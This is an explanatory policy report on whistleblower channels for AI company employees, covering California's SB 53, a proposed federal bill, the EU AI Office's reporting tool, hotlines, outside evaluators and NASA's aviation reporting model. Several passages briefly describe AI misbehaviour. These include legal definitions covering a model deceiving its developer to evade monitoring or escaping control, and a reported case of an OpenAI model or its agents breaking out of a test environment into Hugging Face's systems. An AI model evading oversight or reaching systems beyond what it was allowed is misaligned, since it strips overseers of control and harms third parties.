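Since January 1, 2026, California has required large frontier developers to offer an anonymous channel. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The requirement is in section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code, which SB 53 added and FindLaw reproduces.

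The process is for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the definition of covered employees could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition leaves out contractors, and the section does not mention former employees.

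An earlier version of the bill, from March 2025, was broader and let any employee use the process, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025). OpenAI's policy does not restrict the Integrity Line to certain employees, so AIWI infers that the company may regard all its staff as covered.

A covered employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm in one of these ways:

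- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The March 2025 version set the threshold at more than 100 people, so legislators lowered it while narrowing the group who could report the danger. LawAI still finds the threshold too high and too hard to calculate. An engineer can rarely predict whether a new kind of failure would hurt 40 people or 60. A model that harmed hundreds of people one at a time might never cause a large enough "single incident", and a cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the list whatever its size. Many of the dangers the letter's signatories named, such as entrenched inequality, also fall outside it.

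The other ground for a report, a violation of SB 53 itself, may be more useful. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, notes that a breach can cost up to $1 million. If a team skips a test that the framework promises, an employee can now report a violation of law, where Hilton could see only a broken promise. This closes part of the legal gap that led the signatories to write the letter. It may not help Chloe, though, because keeping a result from the board would be a violation only if the framework promised to show the board such results. Otherwise, it would be poor judgment.

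Once a report arrives, the company must update the sender every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. AIWI noticed that OpenAI's 2026 policy commits to neither, though the law applies to OpenAI either way.

Unlike OpenAI's policy, quarterly sharing guarantees that directors eventually hear of a concern. But if a report arrives just after a quarterly briefing, directors may not see it for three months, and the company could release the model in that time. In Saunders's example of a good process, every board member receives the report at once.

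The law makes an exception for an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report, so the company does not have to share the report with that person. Read literally, the exception still allows the company to do so. It also applies only to the quarterly briefing, so it does not stop an accused executive from running the channel.

### Weak points in the law

SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. LawAI notes that a company could put its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the channel, or an executive who might be the subject of a report. Either arrangement could discourage people from reporting.

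The law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI thinks companies that try are likely to succeed, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. If Chloe's company has 2,000 staff but lets only 100 of them use the process, even a report with no revealing details must have come from one of those 100. A random guess would be 20 times as likely to be right as it would if all staff could use the process. OpenAI's 2024 policy banned attempts to identify reporters, but the company published a revised version without the ban 11 days after SB 53 took effect.

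LawAI also found that the law sets a lower bar for using the channel than for protection against retaliation. A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the danger or violation exists, but the same section protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it does, which requires some objective grounds. Chloe might honestly misread a test result and report a danger that a more careful engineer would have ruled out. If her managers identified her and fired her, she might have no claim under this section, even though she had used the channel properly.

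Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law requires more than good faith and that its definitions will make lawsuits long and expensive. This criticism is fair for the retaliation ban but less fair for the internal process, where good faith is enough.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer. LawAI concedes that a lawsuit could deter companies more. If an employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees. Luskin complains that the law does not specify back pay or other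 damages, but LawAI expects the Labor Code's existing remedies to apply.

To show that her report contributed to her dismissal, an anonymous reporter may also have to prove that the company knew or suspected the report was hers. The better her anonymity works, the easier it is for the company to deny this.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. xAI had crossed the computing threshold but, as far as LawAI could tell, not the revenue threshold. METR's July 2026 guide lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to frontier AI laws, but it covers the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union together. The European computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so a company on the list may not be bound by California's law.

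It is hard to tell whether SB 53 covers Anthropic. The company has stated that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the law covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above that threshold. The statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is exempt. But it means that a company can build some of the most capable models in the world below the threshold, and as training methods improve, more of the companies the law was meant for could fall outside it.

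SB 53's anonymous process resembles the one the letter called for, but the resemblance alone is poor evidence that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, took the idea from the signatories. He had introduced an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, four months before the letter appeared.

### The older rule for accounting complaints

Congress required anonymous channels to company boards long before anyone proposed them for AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, applies to companies listed on US stock exchanges, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their boards' audit committees must set up procedures for employees to confidentially and anonymously raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing.

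The Sarbanes-Oxley rule is closer to the second principle than SB 53 is in one way, because it puts directors who are independent of management in charge of the procedure. Under SB 53, the employee reports to the company, and the directors hear about it later. But Sarbanes-Oxley, unlike SB 53, gives the sender no right to monthly updates, and its procedure is for accounting complaints, so it doesn't cover a report that a model is dangerous.

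A similar rule for AI could put a board's safety committee in charge of the channel, so that Compliance would no longer decide which concerns the directors see. The directors would still have to act on those concerns, which the audit committee members in the University of New Hampshire research often failed to do.

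## Reports to regulators and to an independent expert body

An employee who doubts that her company will pass a concern to its directors can take it to a regulator or an independent expert body. US lawmakers have mostly tried to protect people whose employers find out they reported to the government, rather than make such reports anonymous.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. It would ban employers from firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing people for reporting AI dangers. The ban would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at employers of any size, without the computing and revenue thresholds that limit SB 53.

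The bill protects reports about:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

A memo about weak security, like the one Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's board, could count as a report of a security lapse. The person reporting must reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions, but does not have to be right.

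The clause about danger would close much of the gap that Bullock and Arnold described, because it applies even when no law has been broken. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the bill's defining feature. They note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

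The bill's wording may still cause trouble because it protects a report of a *failure to respond* to a danger. An employee who goes to an agency on the day she discovers a danger may not yet have a failure to report. A court might read the bill generously, but an employer's lawyer would surely raise the point. Chloe is in a stronger position because her managers have already decided to leave the failed test out of their briefing to the board.

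The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General and Congress. Inside the company, it protects reports to a supervisor or to someone with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or independent experts. Even Saunders's example of an independent body, a government office with expertise but no regulatory power, would probably not be covered.

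An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof would be much the same as under SB 53. The deadlines are confusing because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that gives people 90 days to file, yet the bill itself allows up to six years for a lawsuit.

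An employee who wins her case gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million before interest. By contrast, SB 53 caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000. The bill also prevents employers from using contracts or arbitration clauses to take these rights away. Its ban on retaliation extends to the terms of "post-employment", which might cover a threat to a former employee's equity.

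The bill does not create a reporting channel or require any agency to open a hotline, accept unsigned reports or keep a sender's name secret. If an employee files a retaliation complaint, the Labor Department must notify everyone she names in it, including her employer. This is hard to avoid, since an employer cannot answer a complaint it has not seen. But it means someone who reported anonymously has to give up her anonymity to claim the remedy.

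### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

The U.S. Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. The bill tracker on wtfvote.us's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists no action since.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic cosponsor, tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with adding meaningful remedies and coverage for contractors, though the 2025 text already included both.

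An amendment like this competes with many others. On June 24 alone, senators submitted at least 90 amendments to the defense bill, according to the Congressional Record (2026). All 90 were left to "lie on the table", where they stay unless a senator calls them up. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Neither version was law at that point, so the whistleblower amendment was not law either.

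The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft also includes whistleblower protections. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes that bill as a proposal for audits and transparency reports. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

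This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors have to start again.

### California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office

California's SB 53 already bars large frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. But it requires anonymity only in the company's internal reporting process. It does not require the Attorney General to offer an anonymous channel or to keep a sender's name confidential.

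California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a company can't get one by filing a records request. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports each year. Aggregation may not hide much, since LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer in January 2026. If the summary mentions a single report about a cyberattack risk, that company's managers will have a good idea where it came from.

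The European Union's regulator channel comes much closer to the second principle. At the end of November 2025, the European Commission launched a reporting tool for its AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain AI systems can use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says these include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

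According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving a name. A separate tool for complaints from the general public requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

The AI Office runs the tool, so Chloe would not have to trust her employer or a hotline firm that her employer pays. She would still have to trust the Commission, which promises "a high standard of confidentiality" and documented procedures to protect identities. The tool is also narrower than the channel the signatories wanted, because it is meant for violations of the AI Act and not for dangers that no law addresses.

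The Commission's page on the tool does not mention any legal protection for its users, and at the launch they had none under the AI Act. The Commission acknowledged this gap and stressed the tool's encryption instead, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported that protection against retaliation was due to begin on August 2, 2026 under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco, and anonymity may be the only protection the tool offers her.

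### A hotline for people who are not sure

Saunders wanted the independent expert body to have no incentive from the company to play down problems, to be bound by confidentiality, and to have enough standing to issue a general warning. No existing organization clearly meets all three conditions.

In September 2024, three months after the letter, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a less formal channel, a hotline where employees could talk over a worry with an expert before deciding what to do. In *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline*, an article for MIT Technology Review, he argued that formal reporting deters employees who have a worry but little proof. An official accusation may damage an employee's career and her colleagues' reputations, so she has to be fairly sure before making one.

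The laws above protect people from retaliation only if they have at least a reasonable belief, which leaves a gap for employees who are unsure. Suppose Chloe does not know whether the failed test reveals a serious danger or a badly designed test. A half-hour conversation with an expert could keep her from making a mistaken accusation, or convince her to make a justified one. But she would have to describe the test, and her confidentiality agreement may forbid that. The federal bill would not protect her either, because a call to a private hotline is not a report to a regulator.

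The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, already runs a similar service called Third Opinion. Its staff help insiders, who can remain anonymous, to phrase questions without confidential information, then put the questions to independent experts and pass the answers back. AIWI has no obvious reason to play problems down, and it avoids much of the confidentiality problem by not asking for secrets. This also limits what its experts can judge, since the most serious concerns may depend on details that the insider has to leave out. AIWI also has weaker standing because it campaigns for whistleblowers, and a company could dismiss its warnings as advocacy.

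### Outside evaluators and the October 2026 dismissals

METR has the technical skill that a hotline volunteer might lack. After disclosing in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. That gives METR the kind of standing Saunders had in mind. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to give it access to their models and staff, and a company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it too often. METR's confidentiality agreements are usually with the company, so they protect the company's secrets but not necessarily an employee's name.

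Access could soon matter less as a form of pressure. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators embedded access. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on independent auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. An embedded evaluator could check Chloe's claim by looking at the test. But these commitments are voluntary and concern auditing, and an employee who approaches an evaluator in person is not anonymous.

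Within weeks, a dispute at OpenAI showed that named contact with an evaluator can be contentious. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak, who had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote on X that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without giving further details, and that "talking to METR" was his job.

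*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes OpenAI's account. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not specify what each researcher had done.

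Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They dispute that the policies were clear. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. They write that he acted with the knowledge of board members and executives and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.

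Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outside experts. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and according to the letter, the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article on a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They add that rumors linked them to a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI never raised it with them.

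Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The public evidence does not establish this. OpenAI has not released the messages or policies at issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether Korbak sent METR anything he should not have. The researchers fear that the firings have silenced their former colleagues, which is plausible, but they give no examples in their letter.

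The case does show that employees who work with an approved outside expert as part of their job can still end up in a dispute over what they were allowed to share. If the researchers are right, the rules were unclear even to the people who dealt with METR most. If OpenAI is right, employees can still lose their jobs over how they share information with an evaluator the company invited. Either way, a cautious colleague has reason to hesitate before calling METR about a concern. The whistleblower laws would not reassure her much, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

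An anonymous channel would not have helped Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR openly. He and his colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

### Government institutes and the aviation model

Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, come closest to Saunders's example. They employ technical staff, do not regulate, and do not depend on companies for their budgets. Staff at the American institute also have a legal duty of confidentiality, because US federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

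Both institutes rely largely on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. They also answer to governments that want their AI industries to grow. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September 2026, weeks before he signed the accord. An American official might find it hard to issue a general warning about a leading company under him.

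Aviation has had a body like this for 50 years. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same airport six weeks earlier, but the warning had not spread beyond that airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the program to NASA, which has aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots.

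NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends a report with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. These fall outside the program's protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the name attached.
3. Expert analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions.
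4. NASA returns the strip to the sender as proof of filing and keeps no copy of the name.
5. It removes or generalizes other identifying details, such as dates and the names of airlines, before it adds the report to a public database.

The report is therefore confidential while analysts need to ask questions, and anonymous afterward. This avoids much of the problem with anonymous hotlines, where most senders never return to answer questions. NASA has received more than 2 million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a sender's identity. It also sends hazard alerts to the FAA and others without naming the source, much as Saunders wanted the expert body to do.

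Pilots have an extra reason to take part, because the FAA will generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation they report within 10 days, even if it learns of the violation in another way. Chloe would be reporting her managers' decision, not her own mistake, so a waiver would do little for her. An AI version would need to offer something else, such as protection from a lawsuit over her confidentiality agreement.

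The small number of possible sources is the bigger difficulty. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a report about a confusing runway sign could have come from any of thousands. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and sometimes only a few dozen people at one of them know about a given test. An AI reporting body could remove Chloe's name and never publish the company's, but if it asked the company about the test, the company could still narrow the source to the 40 people with access to the result.
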